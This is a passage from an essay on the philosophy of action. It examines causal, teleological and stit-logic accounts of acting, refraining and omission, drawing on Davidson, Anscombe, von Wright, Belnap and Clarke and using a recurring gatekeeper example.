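These replies show that reasons could be causes. The case that they *are* causes depends on there being no better way to understand the "because", and Davidson himself wrote that his scheme was the best available "failing a satisfactory alternative". Most philosophers found this persuasive. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning the earlier consensus, and many now regard the causal view as an obvious truth. Others disagree. The dissertation *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004), for example, argues that Davidson's argument has a more complicated structure than people usually suppose and does not succeed.

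### Causes that take the wrong route

Davidson also found the most serious problem for his own theory. He imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. He has a primary reason for loosening his hold, and it causes his hold to loosen, but he does not let go intentionally or perform any action at all.

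In a second type of *deviant causal chain*, the person does act, but the result comes about in the wrong way. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted his enemy dead and caused his death by shooting, yet it is doubtful that he killed him intentionally.

The climber is a problem for Mises too. The climber is uneasy, can picture being free of the weight, and expects that letting go would bring this about, so he meets all three of Mises's conditions. His hands also open just as they would if he were acting. A defender of Mises would reply, correctly, that the climber has not *employed* any means. But the definition takes the idea of employing a means for granted, and the climber shows that having an end, a suitable belief and the matching movement isn't enough.

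Davidson concluded that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", but he despaired of saying what that way is. He still saw value in the theory because it explains action without adding mysterious acts of will, even if it does not define action in simpler terms.

Others have tried to complete the definition, many by giving intentions a larger role. Davidson had first tried to explain intentions away, but he changed his mind because someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it. The intention then has no action to belong to. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that wanting clean teeth and believing a dentist could clean them is not enough to send someone to the dentist, because the person also has to form the intention to go.

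Alfred Mele suggests that an action is intentional only if the intention is its *proximate cause*, the last cause before the action. By this test, the climber does not act intentionally, because his nervousness comes between his thoughts and the movement of his hands. However, nerve signals also come between the keeper's intention and the turning of the wheel. The proposal therefore works only if there is a reason to count nerve signals as part of acting and a fit of nerves as an interruption.

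A more promising condition is that the behaviour must be sensitive to feedback. A climber who lets go on purpose will adjust his grip if the rope is sticky, and will change his approach if he notices that a safety latch fastens the rope to his hips. The nervous climber's hands would open in the same way regardless. This test shows what is wrong with his movement, whereas the first proposal only locates the problem in the causal chain.

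The wild pigs example needs separate treatment, because the man who fired could have adjusted his aim as skilfully as anyone. Mele and Paul Moser propose that a person brings about a result intentionally only if it comes about roughly as he planned, and this man's plan did not include a stampede. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that none of these solutions is generally accepted.

### Guidance, and the spider

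Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that to distinguish actions from mere happenings, we should look at what happens while the agent is acting. Causal theories instead place the essential difference between the two in "their prior causal histories", as he puts it in a sentence quoted in Butterfill's *Lecture 14*. On his account, a person who acts *guides* the movements of his body as they occur. The nervous climber does not guide the opening of his hands, so he is not acting, whatever caused them to open.

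Philosophers dispute whether this repairs the causal theory or replaces it. Kieran Setiya treats guidance as something that desires do, so a desire to do something must keep steering the behaviour after starting it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends that we stop trying to rescue causal theories and build an account on the idea that control identifies agency. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because a desire that steers a movement is still one of its causes, though it acts throughout the movement and not only at the beginning. The requirement that Frankfurt's view gives up is that the movement should come from a reason.

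A spider crossing the ground moves its legs, but if a child picks it up and bends its legs, the spider isn't moving them. Frankfurt says, in a passage reproduced in *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, that this contrast and the corresponding one in human life "are the same". A spider can therefore act even if it has no beliefs or desires to serve as a primary reason. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action classes the spider's movement as purposeful activity, a level between involuntary behaviour and intentional action.

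Guidance requires the agent to control the movement while it is going on, which Mises never mentions. It doesn't require the agent to picture a better state of affairs or expect anything, as Mises's definition does. This is an advantage if we want to know what people and spiders have in common. But we can't use guidance alone to determine what the keeper did on purpose, since he guides his legs equally well when he paces the bank without thinking about it.

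It also matters who is doing the guiding. The keeper's pupils widen as the light fades and narrow when he strikes a match, so some mechanism is regulating them, but *he* isn't. Frankfurt distinguishes purposive behaviour that we can attribute to a creature "as agent" from purposive behaviour that we cannot. This is the right distinction, but it relies on the notion of an agent, so someone who lacks that notion can't use the distinction to draw the line.

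### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe gave a different account in *Intention* (1957). She begins with the question "Why?", used to ask for the agent's reason for acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes intentional actions to be those to which this question applies.

In Anscombe's main example, we can keep asking why a man is doing what he is doing. He is moving his arms up and down to operate a pump, and he is operating the pump to supply a house with water that somebody has poisoned. He is doing that to poison the people who live there, and he wants to kill them to bring about world peace.

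Each answer gives the end to which the previous item was a means, so the descriptions form a series of means and ends. Anscombe and Mises agree closely on this, though she thinks the man performs one action, which the answers describe more and more broadly, rather than a string of separate actions, each of which brings about the next. Davidson took the same view of the switch and the light, and acknowledged that Anscombe had stated it before him.

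Anscombe disagrees with Mises about what the agent has to know. Suppose the pump squeaks, and a neighbour asks the man why he is keeping her awake. If he says "I was not aware I was doing that", he has rejected the question, and his action is not intentional under the description "keeping her awake". Likewise, he is pumping water intentionally only if he understands that he is pumping it.

Anscombe adds that the man knows this *without observation*. I have to look at the blackboard to find out what somebody else is writing, but not to find out what I am writing. We know the position of our own limbs in a similar way. Her view is surprising because it extends such knowledge to public events. Anyone can watch the man pumping water, yet he knows about it in a way that the onlookers do not.

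An agent's knowledge of what he is doing also differs from an observer's in where the mistake lies when thought and action don't match. If an onlooker says "he is closing the gate" while the gatekeeper is opening it, the onlooker is wrong about what is happening. If the gatekeeper means to close the gate but turns the wheel the wrong way, the mistake is in what he does. Anscombe, following Aquinas, expressed this by calling practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". On the usual reading, she meant a *formal* cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. On this reading, a man's understanding of what he is doing is part of what makes it a case of pumping water on purpose.

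Davidson's picture is quite different. In a passage that Leiter Reports (2011) reproduces, the philosopher Frederick Stoutland says that it treats our basic relations to the world as causal. Beliefs and desires cause the fingers to move, which flips the switch, which turns on the light. For Anscombe, the agent's thought is not an earlier event that sets off the others. Her account can therefore deal with the nervous climber simply. If we ask him why he is loosening his hold, he will say that he didn't mean to, and the question no longer applies.

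### Must an agent know what he is doing?

Davidson argues that someone can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. He gives the example of a man who presses hard on a page, intending to make ten carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies, and surely making them intentionally, but he does not know that he is.

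Anscombe's followers have several arguments on the other side. One is that someone who says "I didn't realise I was doing that" seems not to have been doing it on purpose. But people normally say this when they had no idea what they were doing. The copier has a very good idea of what he might be doing and only lacks certainty, so the argument does not apply to him.

A second argument is that anyone who is doing something intentionally can properly say that he is doing it, and nobody can properly say what he does not know, so anyone who is doing something intentionally must know that he is doing it. The copier is a counterexample to the first premise. If we asked him, he should say only that he was *trying* to make ten copies, because it would be rash to say that he was making them.

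In his 1971 paper "Agency", Davidson still wrote that an agent must know what he is doing under some description, and the copier knows that he is pressing hard on the paper. So the dispute is over whether an agent must know what he is doing under *every* description under which he does it intentionally. The carbon-copy case is good evidence that he doesn't have to, and some philosophers who still draw on Anscombe have given up her more ambitious claims.

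The weaker requirement still adds a condition to Mises's three, because a person can want a result and expect his behaviour to produce it without thereby knowing what he is doing now. It also fits the keeper who heaves at a jammed wheel. He wrongly believes that he is closing the gate, but he knows that he is pushing the wheel.

### Explaining by purpose alone

Davidson challenged his opponents to say, without mentioning causes, what distinguishes the reason a person acted on from the other reasons he had. George Wilson and Scott Sehon take up the challenge with a *teleological* view of action. They hold that when we say why somebody acted, we state the goal towards which he directed his behaviour, not an earlier cause of it, and that we cannot translate this statement into one about causes.

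Guido Löhrer and Sehon (2016) give the account closest to Mises's in this section, because it rests on the notion of acting *for* an end. Unlike Mises's, their account addresses Davidson's question, and it does so with *counterfactuals*, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even if it had tasted dull, then she ate it for her health. Similarly, if Larry would have gone to the barber whether or not Gus sold cream soda, but would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair, then he went for the haircut.

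The method works for these cases, but it can go wrong when a person would have done the same thing for another reason. For example, a keeper closes the gate to keep the field dry, without thinking of the inspector who is due at seven. If the field had not mattered, he would have remembered the inspector and closed the gate to please him. Because he would have closed the gate anyway, the field was not his reason by Mary's test, even though it was the only thing he had in mind.

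A defender of the teleological view can add more counterfactuals, such as what the keeper would do next if he saw water getting into the field through a hole in the bank. Enough of these may separate the two reasons. But a causal theorist will then ask what makes the counterfactuals true, and will suggest that the keeper's desires and beliefs do so by causing his behaviour. On the teleological view, the counterfactuals hold because the behaviour has a certain goal, and there is no deeper explanation. Most philosophers have sided with Davidson and rejected non-causal theories. But the teleological view still weakens his argument, which relied on the causal theory having no alternative.

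The teleological view also has an advantage in the case of the climber. He did not loosen his hold *in order to* be rid of the weight, so on this view he did not act, and there is no need to trace how his thoughts led his hands to loosen. But the view leaves "in order to" unexplained. Some philosophers also argue that rivals of the causal theory face problems parallel to deviance, so these rivals may not escape the difficulty.

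### Bodily movements and the keeper who stays still

Davidson's theory leads him to claim that whatever people do by moving is the same event as the bodily movement, under a description that mentions one of its effects. "We never do more than move our bodies," he writes; "the rest is up to nature." His example is a queen who kills the king by moving her hand so as to pour poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, the poison kills him without her doing anything more. Davidson concludes that her killing the king and her moving her hand are one event, not two successive actions.

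This is plausible for the keeper who closes the gate. He moves his arms, and what happens to the wheel, the gate and the water follows from that. It is much harder to apply to the keeper who wants the flood. He has a primary reason for leaving the gate open, and he seems to leave it open intentionally, but he may make no movement that could be the action. Wittgenstein's subtraction had the same problem.

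In a 1963 footnote, Davidson said he would call anything an agent does intentionally an action, "including intentional omissions". In 1971 he asked readers to interpret "bodily movement" generously enough to cover standing fast and mental acts such as deciding. He called these examples difficult and set them aside.

The description "standing fast" would fit a keeper who stood still beside the wheel with his hands behind his back, but our keeper may be eating his lunch. He eats because he is hungry, so his wish for a flood does not cause the eating. Nor does the eating cause the flood, since the water would have come in even if he had skipped the meal. The same difficulty will arise for anything else he is doing with his body, unless he is doing it to bring about the flood.

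His decision won't serve either, since it may take a second at noon, and he may still be leaving the gate open at three.

It is therefore hard to find a bodily movement identical with the keeper's leaving the gate open. Davidson held that whatever a person does intentionally is an action, and that every action is a bodily movement. If the keeper leaves the gate open intentionally, and none of his movements is identical with leaving it open, one of those claims must be false.

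## Action as a choice among alternatives

The keeper who wants the flood was a problem for Davidson because Davidson looked for a bodily movement to identify with leaving the gate open. Other philosophers instead compare what happened with what could have happened, and ask whether the difference depended on the agent, as it can when the keeper stays still.

### Interfering with the course of nature

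The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed a theory of this kind in his Gifford Lectures at St Andrews in 1959 and 1960. *Act and Ability*, later a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), describes acting as interfering with "the course of nature", so to decide what somebody did, we need to know what would have happened without him. A person can open a door only if it is closed and would not have opened "of itself". If a spring pulls the door open whenever it closes, nobody can open it, though somebody could hold it shut.

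Von Wright takes a state of affairs, such as a door being open, and asks whether it holds now and whether it will change by itself. The two answers give four possible situations, each of which allows one elementary type of act and one matching *forbearance*.

| Situation | Act | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|
| The state is absent and will stay absent | Producing it | Letting it stay absent |
| The state is absent but will come about | Suppressing it | Letting it come about |
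| The state is present and will remain | Destroying it | Letting it remain |
| The state is present but will vanish | Preserving it | Letting it vanish |

Suppose the field is dry and the river is certain to flood it if the gate stays open. A keeper who closes the gate preserves the dry state, and a keeper who leaves the gate open lets it vanish.

The gate itself is open and would otherwise stay open, so closing it destroys that state. Von Wright counts closing the gate and keeping the field dry as two acts, whereas Davidson and Anscombe would call them one action under two descriptions. He identifies an act by its *result*, the change or state that must come about for the act to have been done. He accepts that two acts can look exactly alike because the agent makes the same movements in both.

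Von Wright compares what happens when someone acts with what would have happened if nature had been left to itself, not with what other people would have done. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference given what the other did, but von Wright says that each killed him. However, somebody who shoots a man at the very moment he dies of a stroke has not killed him.

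### Not doing what one can do

Forbearing is more than not doing. If a window is already shut, I don't shut it, but I don't forbear to shut it either. Nor do I forbear to change the weather. Von Wright therefore defines forbearing in terms of ability: an agent forbears to do something on a given occasion if and only if he can do it and doesn't. He then describes three stronger senses, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

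- The agent knows that he can do it on this occasion.
- He decides to leave it undone.
- He feels an inclination to do it.

The keeper who wants the flood refrains from closing the gate in a sense that requires him to know he could close it and decide not to, but not to feel inclined to close it. The forgetful keeper forbears only in a weaker sense. He could have closed the gate and didn't, which is enough for the basic definition. He did not decide to leave it open, and whether he knew he could close it depends on whether we still know things we have momentarily forgotten.

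The basic definition covers more people than we might expect. For von Wright, being able to do something means knowing how to do it and succeeding on most occasions, and this ability does not change from one occasion to the next. A sleeping keeper still knows how to close gates, so he seems to forbear to close this one. Von Wright also counts a failed attempt at something within the agent's ability as forbearing, which would include the keeper who heaves at a jammed wheel. He admits that "failing to do" might be closer to ordinary usage, but his ruling has the advantage that an agent with the ability and opportunity to do something always either does it or forbears to do it.

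Like Mises, von Wright counts some inaction as action. He calls acts and forbearances two "modes of action" and sees no difference in principle between their consequences. If the keeper lets the field flood and the crop rots, the rotten crop is a consequence of his forbearance.

This works well when the outcome depends entirely on the agent. But van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022), in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, object that von Wright's four types are arguably too strong, because they assume that acting ensures one outcome and not acting ensures the opposite, when often neither is true. For example, leaving the gate open does not determine whether the field floods if the river will reach the field only with rain this afternoon.

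### Moments, histories and choices

The logic of "seeing to it that", or *stit* for short, allows for this uncertainty. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and John Horty, who were among its main developers, wanted a logic in which "the keeper sees to it that the field stays dry" could be part of longer sentences, including ones about what he refrained from doing.

Belnap (1991) complains in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* that philosophers who followed Davidson in treating actions as events had neglected such sentences. He points out that events, unlike sentences, have no negations. There may be no event of not closing the gate, but "the keeper closes the gate" has an ordinary negation, and we can ask whether the keeper saw to it that the negation was true.

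The models have three main ingredients:

- A *moment* is a point in the development of the whole world. Moments form a tree that branches towards the future, so each moment has one past but may have many possible futures.
- A *history* is one complete path through the tree.
- A *choice cell* is a set of histories that pass through the same moment and are compatible with one of the agent's choices there. Each history through the moment belongs to exactly one of the agent's cells.

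By choosing, the agent rules out every history outside one cell. Which history within that cell occurs may still depend on the weather or on other people. The agent can't choose now between histories that divide only later. If there are several agents, every combination of their choices must be possible.

We can now define what it is to see to something. *The deliberative stit* (1996), a review of a paper by Horty and Belnap, gives two conditions. Write D*A* for "the agent sees to it that *A*". Then D*A* is true at a moment on a given history if and only if:

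- *Guarantee*: *A* is true on every history in the cell that the agent has chosen.
- *Openness*: *A* is false on at least one history through the moment.

This is the *deliberative* version of the logic. The Chellas version, named after Brian Chellas, keeps the guarantee condition but drops openness, so an agent also sees to whatever was going to happen anyway. In an example from Ruhr University Bochum's course notes *Seeing to it that*, a student can study or slack while rain is inevitable. On the Chellas version, she sees to it that it rains whichever she does. The deliberative version avoids this result. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) explains that we can define it from the Chellas version by adding the openness condition. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) applies the same idea to define obligations that an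 agent could violate.

### The keeper's two cells

Suppose the keeper is about to go home at noon, so he has one chance to close the gate. The field will flood only if the gate is open and it rains, and whether it will rain is not yet settled. Four histories pass through this moment.

| History | Keeper's choice | Weather | Field tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closes the gate | Rain | Dry |
| 2 | Closes the gate | No rain | Dry |
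| 3 | Leaves it open | Rain | Flooded |
| 4 | Leaves it open | No rain | Dry |

The keeper has two choice cells. Histories 1 and 2 make up the cell for closing the gate, and histories 3 and 4 make up the cell for leaving it open.

If he closes the gate, he sees to it that the field stays dry. The field is dry on both histories in his cell but flooded on history 3, so the outcome was open.

If he leaves the gate open, he does not see to it that the field floods, even if it rains and the field floods. His cell also contains history 4, on which the field stays dry, so his choice does not guarantee a flood. Belnap says of a similar case that such a choice only "risks" the outcome.

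The keeper still sees to it that the gate is open tonight by leaving it open. He also sees to it that the field floods *if it rains*, which is true throughout his cell and false on history 1. If rain were certain, only histories 1 and 3 would remain, and he would see to it that the field floods by leaving the gate open. Von Wright's table describes such cases.

### Refraining as a kind of doing

We can define refraining from *A* as D¬D*A*, where ¬ means "not". The agent sees to it that he does not see to it that *A*. In the deliberative version, this is equivalent to von Wright's basic definition of forbearing, which requires only that the agent can do something and does not do it.

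To show this, write ◇*B* for "*B* is true on at least one history through this moment". The claim is that

D¬D*A* is equivalent to ¬D*A* and ◇D*A*.

The proof uses the fact that D*A* has the same truth value on every history in a cell. Guarantee depends only on the cell, and openness depends only on the moment, so neither can vary within the cell.

Suppose the agent refrains, so D¬D*A* is true. By guarantee, ¬D*A* is true on every history in his cell, including the actual one. By openness, ¬D*A* is false on some history, so D*A* is true there. He therefore does not see to it that *A*, but it was possible for him to do so.

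Suppose that ¬D*A* and ◇D*A* are true. Since D*A* is false on the actual history, it is false throughout the agent's cell, so his choice guarantees ¬D*A*. Since D*A* is true on some history through the moment, ¬D*A* was not already settled. Both conditions for D¬D*A* are therefore met.

The keeper who leaves the gate open therefore refrains from keeping the field dry. He does not see to it that the field stays dry, but he would have done so by closing the gate. This holds on history 4 as well as history 3, so he refrains even if no rain falls and the field stays dry. But a keeper who closes the gate does not refrain from flooding the field, because neither of his choices would have guaranteed a flood.

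The equivalence also tells us what it takes to refrain from refraining, which we write as D¬D¬D*A*. Applying the result above to ¬D*A* in place of *A*, we get

D¬D¬D*A* is equivalent to ¬D¬D*A* and ◇D¬D*A*.

The right-hand side says that the agent does not refrain from *A* but could have refrained. We can simplify it in three steps:

1. He could have refrained if and only if he could have seen to it that *A*. If refraining was possible, then by the first equivalence D*A* was possible. Conversely, if D*A* was possible, openness implies that *A* is false on some history. Nobody sees to something false, so D*A* is false on that history too, and the agent refrains there.
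2. By the first equivalence, an agent who does not refrain either sees to it that *A* or could not have done so.
3. The first step rules out the second possibility. So he sees to it that *A*.

Conversely, if D*A* is true, the agent is not refraining from *A*, and by the first step he could have refrained, so he is refraining from refraining from *A*. Refraining from refraining from *A* is therefore equivalent to seeing to it that *A*. For example, the keeper can refrain from refraining from keeping the field dry only by keeping it dry.

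These results agree with the published ones. Ruhr University Bochum states the first equivalence as a theorem of the deliberative version, and proves that the ability to act is equivalent to the ability to refrain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* credits Horty's 2001 book with a framework in which the two definitions of refraining are provably equivalent, but notes that the equivalence holds only in some frameworks. The equivalence fails in the Chellas version, where merely not seeing to something implies seeing to it that one doesn't. A keeper who has no influence over the weather would then count as refraining from making it rain.

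Belnap and Perloff's own version, the *achievement* stit, relates a present fact to an earlier choice that guaranteed it. In that version, refraining from refraining implies doing only if there are no "busy choosers", who make infinitely many real choices within a limited period. Belnap draws a counterexample with a busy chooser but admits he doesn't understand it intuitively. He has little patience with attempts to find more ordinary exceptions, such as stories about locked rooms or people who get themselves drunk.

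### How strict should the guarantee be?

The guarantee condition is demanding. Suppose we add a history, however unlikely, on which the keeper closes the gate but the river bank bursts and the field floods anyway. Closing the gate no longer guarantees a dry field, so the keeper who closes it does not see to it that the field stays dry. The keeper who leaves the gate open no longer refrains from keeping the field dry, because he could not have guaranteed that it would stay dry.

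We could leave very unlikely histories out of the model, but then the verdict depends on the cutoff we choose. Or we could use a weaker relation from Van Berkel and colleagues, who say that a set of actions *causally contributes* to an end-state only if the end-state would have been different without those actions. Leaving the gate open on history 3 passes this test, since a closed gate would have kept the water out. This relation seems closer to what we mean when we blame the keeper for the flood.

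An outcome can also depend on what other agents choose. In another example from Ruhr University Bochum, a seminar goes well if the student studies and the professor prepares. Neither can guarantee a good seminar alone, but together they can, because their combined choices leave fewer histories open than either choice does.

Now suppose that two keepers look after two gates, that rain is certain, and that the field stays dry only if both gates are closed. Neither keeper can see to it alone that the field stays dry, so neither refrains from keeping it dry. But a keeper who leaves his gate open sees to it that the field floods, since it will flood whatever his colleague does. This reverses the case with one gate and uncertain rain, where the keeper refrained from keeping the field dry without seeing to it that it flooded.

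The example also gave the keeper only one chance to act. If he stays beside the gate until three, his choice at noon does not guarantee that the gate will be open at three, because he may change his mind. Belnap discusses a runner who finishes a mile in ten minutes but could have dropped out at any point. No single choice guaranteed the finish, so Belnap attributes it to a chain of choices. In *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action*, Müller argues that standard stit theory still cannot describe what somebody *is doing* while he is doing it. His extension of the theory links refraining to the agent's current strategy. That suits a keeper who spends the afternoon leaving the gate open, since he is following a plan that covers more than one moment.

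### What the logic leaves out

The analysis so far does not depend on what the keeper wants or believes. A keeper who wants the flood, one who doesn't care, and one who thinks an open gate will drain the field all have the same two cells. If they leave the gate open, the same stit sentences are true of them.

The logic also has no term for means. When the keeper closes the gate, he sees to it that the gate is closed and that the field stays dry, but these sentences leave out that he does one *by* doing the other. For Mises, that connection made his behaviour an action. Van Berkel and colleagues therefore include particular actions in their models, such as cutting the tape on a parcel with a knife, and ask how well each serves a purpose.

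Belnap left intention out deliberately. He wanted a simplified account exact enough to let us calculate whether refraining from refraining implies doing, instead of arguing over stories. He also thought that sentences about duties, permissions, promises and abilities should be understood as sentences about what an agent sees to. If so, it helps to have the logic of seeing to it before we study any of them. Belnap, Perloff and Ming Xu later described their book *Facing the Future*, in a passage quoted by Wolfl, as about "the causal structure of agency and action".

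The basic definition of action does not require knowledge, but logicians can add it. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) distinguishes *causal* ability from *epistemic* ability. A person has causal ability if it is possible that she sees to it that *A*, and on one proposal she has epistemic ability if it is possible that she knows she is seeing to it. Someone who could open a safe by turning the dial to a number she doesn't know has only causal ability. Leaving knowledge out of the basic definition is an advantage because we could not state this difference otherwise.

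This defends the logic well as a tool, but less well as a complete account of action. The model assumes that its cells represent choices. Davidson's nervous climber could have kept hold of the rope, and he loosened his grip, so we might draw one cell for holding on and another for letting go. The logic would then imply that he saw to it that the rope slipped. To avoid this conclusion, we have to decide beforehand that letting go was not a choice, and the logic doesn't help us decide that.

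### The keeper who forgets

The forgetful keeper raises the same problem. If we draw his cells by what he could physically have done, he has one for closing the gate and one for leaving it open. He could have kept the field dry and didn't, so he refrains from keeping it dry, just like the keeper who wants the flood. The definition D¬D*A* doesn't require a deliberate choice, although it sounds as if it does. It is equivalent to von Wright's basic definition of forbearing, which doesn't even require awareness.

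We could instead draw cells only for the options the forgetful keeper has in mind. He then has no cell for closing the gate, so he doesn't refrain from closing it. Belnap allows for something like this when he calls a sleeper's choice *vacuous*, meaning that a single cell contains every history through the moment. But the keeper is awake and making real choices, so we could remove closing the gate from his options only by using his state of mind to draw the cells, as with the Austrian economists' menus.

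Adding knowledge to the logic is more promising, and there are independent reasons to do it. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) argues that we should in principle excuse an agent who failed to fulfil an obligation because it did not know how. That would excuse a new keeper whom nobody has shown how to work the wheel. It doesn't clearly apply to the forgetful keeper, who knows how to close the gate. He hasn't made any decision about the gate, but von Wright required a decision only in his stronger senses of forbearing. The choice cells cannot show whether the keeper made one, because they represent what he could have brought about, whether or not he considered it.

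## Does an agent who decides not to intervene act?

Choice cells cannot show whether the keeper decided anything, but suppose we know that he did. At noon he thought about the gate and decided to let the field flood. He probably acted then, since making a decision is usually thought to be a mental act. It is less clear that he went on acting for the rest of the afternoon, when all he had to do was leave the gate alone.

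### Reasons for saying yes

People choose not to do things, have reasons for it, and get results that way. A prisoner goes on hunger strike to make the governor give in. Shoppers boycott a brand of coffee until the company raises wages. A sentry who has taken a bribe stays silent so that a raiding party can get past him. Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to all these people. They can answer it by naming an end, and not eating, not buying or not shouting is their means to it.

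The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a university whose staff are angry about cuts. Mary wears a T-shirt with a slogan on it, Terry writes to the local paper, and Larry stays away from the department's holiday party. Larry is protesting as much as the other two. If Mary's and Terry's protests count as actions because they deliberately express disapproval, it seems arbitrary not to count Larry's.

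We also praise and blame people for what they don't do. A court martial would try the sentry for his silence, not only for deciding on it. If he had decided to stay silent but then shouted after all, in time to wake the garrison, he would be much less to blame.

These are good reasons to think that people exercise their agency when they refrain, but they don't quite establish that refraining is an action. In *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, Jennifer Hornsby (1998) holds that we can praise or blame someone even where no event is an action of theirs. In her example, Jane intentionally does not answer a question, but in Hornsby's view there is no event of Jane's not answering.

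The hunger strike is also a less clear example than it looks, because a striker usually announces the strike, pushes plates away and struggles if the guards try to feed him, all of which are ordinary actions. A shopper who quietly stops buying one brand of coffee may do nothing similar.

### Reasons for saying no

If the keeper closed the gate, we can say where he did it and how long it took. If he left it open, it is much harder to say where that happened. It might have happened in the hut where he was sitting, or at the gate, even though he wasn't there. If he caught a bus into town, it would be odd to say that his leaving the gate open travelled with him.

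Clarke (2012), in *Absence of action*, takes this as a sign that there is usually nothing there to locate. When somebody omits to do something, what we have is the absence of an action, and an absence, he argues, is not a thing of any kind. He considers several things that an omission might be, and rejects them all:

- It might be a fact, such as the fact that the keeper didn't close the gate. But a fact in this sense is just a truth, and leaving a gate open is not something that could be true or false.
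- It might be one of the possible actions that the agent didn't perform. But the keeper could have closed the gate at noon or at two, quickly or slowly, and no one of these possible closings has a better claim than the rest to be his omission. The proposal also confuses the missing action with its absence.
- It might be a negative state of affairs, in which the keeper is somehow tied to a property he lacks. Clarke admits that he can't prove there are no such things. He sees no good reason to believe in them.

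The obvious objection is that we often talk about omissions and even count them. Clarke might say, for example, that he left his office lights on today for the second time this month. He replies that this can be true if there were two days this month on which he was supposed to turn out the lights and didn't. The days, the office and the lights all exist, and nothing else has to exist for the sentence to be true. He treats the place and time of an omission similarly. Suppose Ann promised to collect Bob from the airport at 2:30 in the morning and didn't go. Her promise determines which place and time are relevant, and no action of hers took place there then. Clarke concedes that he has no theory of how sentences about omissions get their meaning, so his answer is plausible but incomplete.

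Sleep gives another reason to doubt that intentional omissions are actions. Clarke, in *Reply to Sartorio*, describes Tom, who goes home to bed while his friends vow to drink until dawn. At sunrise Tom is intentionally omitting to join their toast, though he is asleep. If his omission is an action, people can act while unconscious.

### Negative acts

Some refraining clearly involves an action. For example, a policeman who is tempted to shoot a fleeing suspect holds his arm tightly against his side to stop himself. The philosopher Myles Brand used this example in *The Language of Not Doing* (1971). He proposed that a person refrains from doing something if and only if he doesn't do it and does something else to prevent himself from doing it. Bruce Vermazen later called this "displacement refraining" in a paper on *negative acts*, or acts of not doing something.

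A keeper with a troubled conscience might refrain in this way. He wants the flood but keeps catching himself on the way to the wheel, so he locks himself in the hut and throws the key out of the window. The keeper in the story, however, eats his lunch because he is hungry, not to keep himself from the wheel, so by Brand's definition he doesn't refrain at all. That is hard to accept, because he seems to let the field flood just as deliberately as the man who threw away the key.

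Clarke's *Negative Agency* (2022) gives another case in which refraining is plainly an action. A mime stands frozen on a pavement for several minutes. To keep the pose, she has to monitor her body and constantly adjust the tension in her muscles. Her not moving happens where and when she holds the pose, is just as tiring, and has the same causes and effects, so there is every reason to say that it *is* her holding the pose. Only the description is negative, just as we can describe the dwarf planet Eris as the most massive non-planet directly orbiting the Sun, although Eris itself is not negative.

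This helps to explain why Kent Bach argued in 2010 that no actions are negative in any interesting sense. Refraining is sometimes not an action at all, and when it is one, as with the mime, it is an ordinary action with a negative name.

Davidson came to accept that some omissions, but only a limited range, are bodily movements under a negative description. Michael Smith, who defends a theory like Davidson's, goes much further and counts any position of the body as a bodily movement. Suppose a woman decides not to take a chocolate, and her arm stays at her side. Smith says she controls where her arm is, because she makes sure it doesn't move towards the box, and so her arm's staying at her side counts as her act of refraining.

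Clarke replies that gravity alone may be keeping the woman's arms at her sides, where they were already hanging before she decided. She could move them if she wanted to, but she could also move the chocolates, and nobody would say that she is keeping the chocolates in their box. The position of her arms is *under* her control although she isn't *controlling* it, and the same is usually true of her breathing. This seems right, and it applies even better to the keeper, whose gate would stay open if he never thought about it again.

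### Payton: refraining as the event that ensures it

Payton (2021) offers another way to find an event in such cases. In *The Logical Form of Negative Action Sentences II*, a chapter of his book *Negative Actions*, he proposes that somebody omits or refrains from doing something when some behaviour of hers *ensures* that she doesn't do it. The behaviour can be ordinary, and unlike Brand, Payton doesn't require her to engage in it in order to stop herself. In *Realizer-Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Events* he concludes that the ordinary behaviour and the refraining are the same event, so we needn't believe in absences or other negative entities.

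On this view, the keeper's sitting in his hut is the same thing as his leaving the gate open, because he can't turn the wheel while sitting there. That would solve Davidson's problem of finding a movement or posture to identify with leaving the gate open. It would also answer the objection that the keeper is eating because he is hungry, not because he wants a flood. The relevant behaviour could be staying in the hut, which his wish for a flood may well explain, since he would have got up if he had wanted a dry field.

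Payton argues partly from the way we talk. We can say that an officer saw the sentry fail to raise the alarm, or that the sentry kept quiet deliberately, in the guardhouse, for an hour. These sentences are easy to understand if they describe an event that the officer could see and that took place somewhere.

Clarke has several examples on the other side. In one, a child playing hide-and-seek crouches behind a chair. Holding still is difficult for her, but not leaping up and shouting is easy. If her holding still and her not leaping up and shouting are the same event, that event is both difficult and easy. Payton has a fair reply to this example. A single event can be fast for a swim but slow for a Channel crossing, so perhaps the child's is difficult as an act of holding still and easy as an act of not shouting.

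A harder example is a doctor who was dining at a restaurant when she should have been giving a patient a life-saving injection. The patient died. The death didn't depend on the dining, because she would otherwise have been dancing. A defender of Payton could say that the dancing would then have been the omission, and that the patient would have died of that instead. But this makes the particular event seem irrelevant, since what matters to the patient is that the doctor gave no injection.

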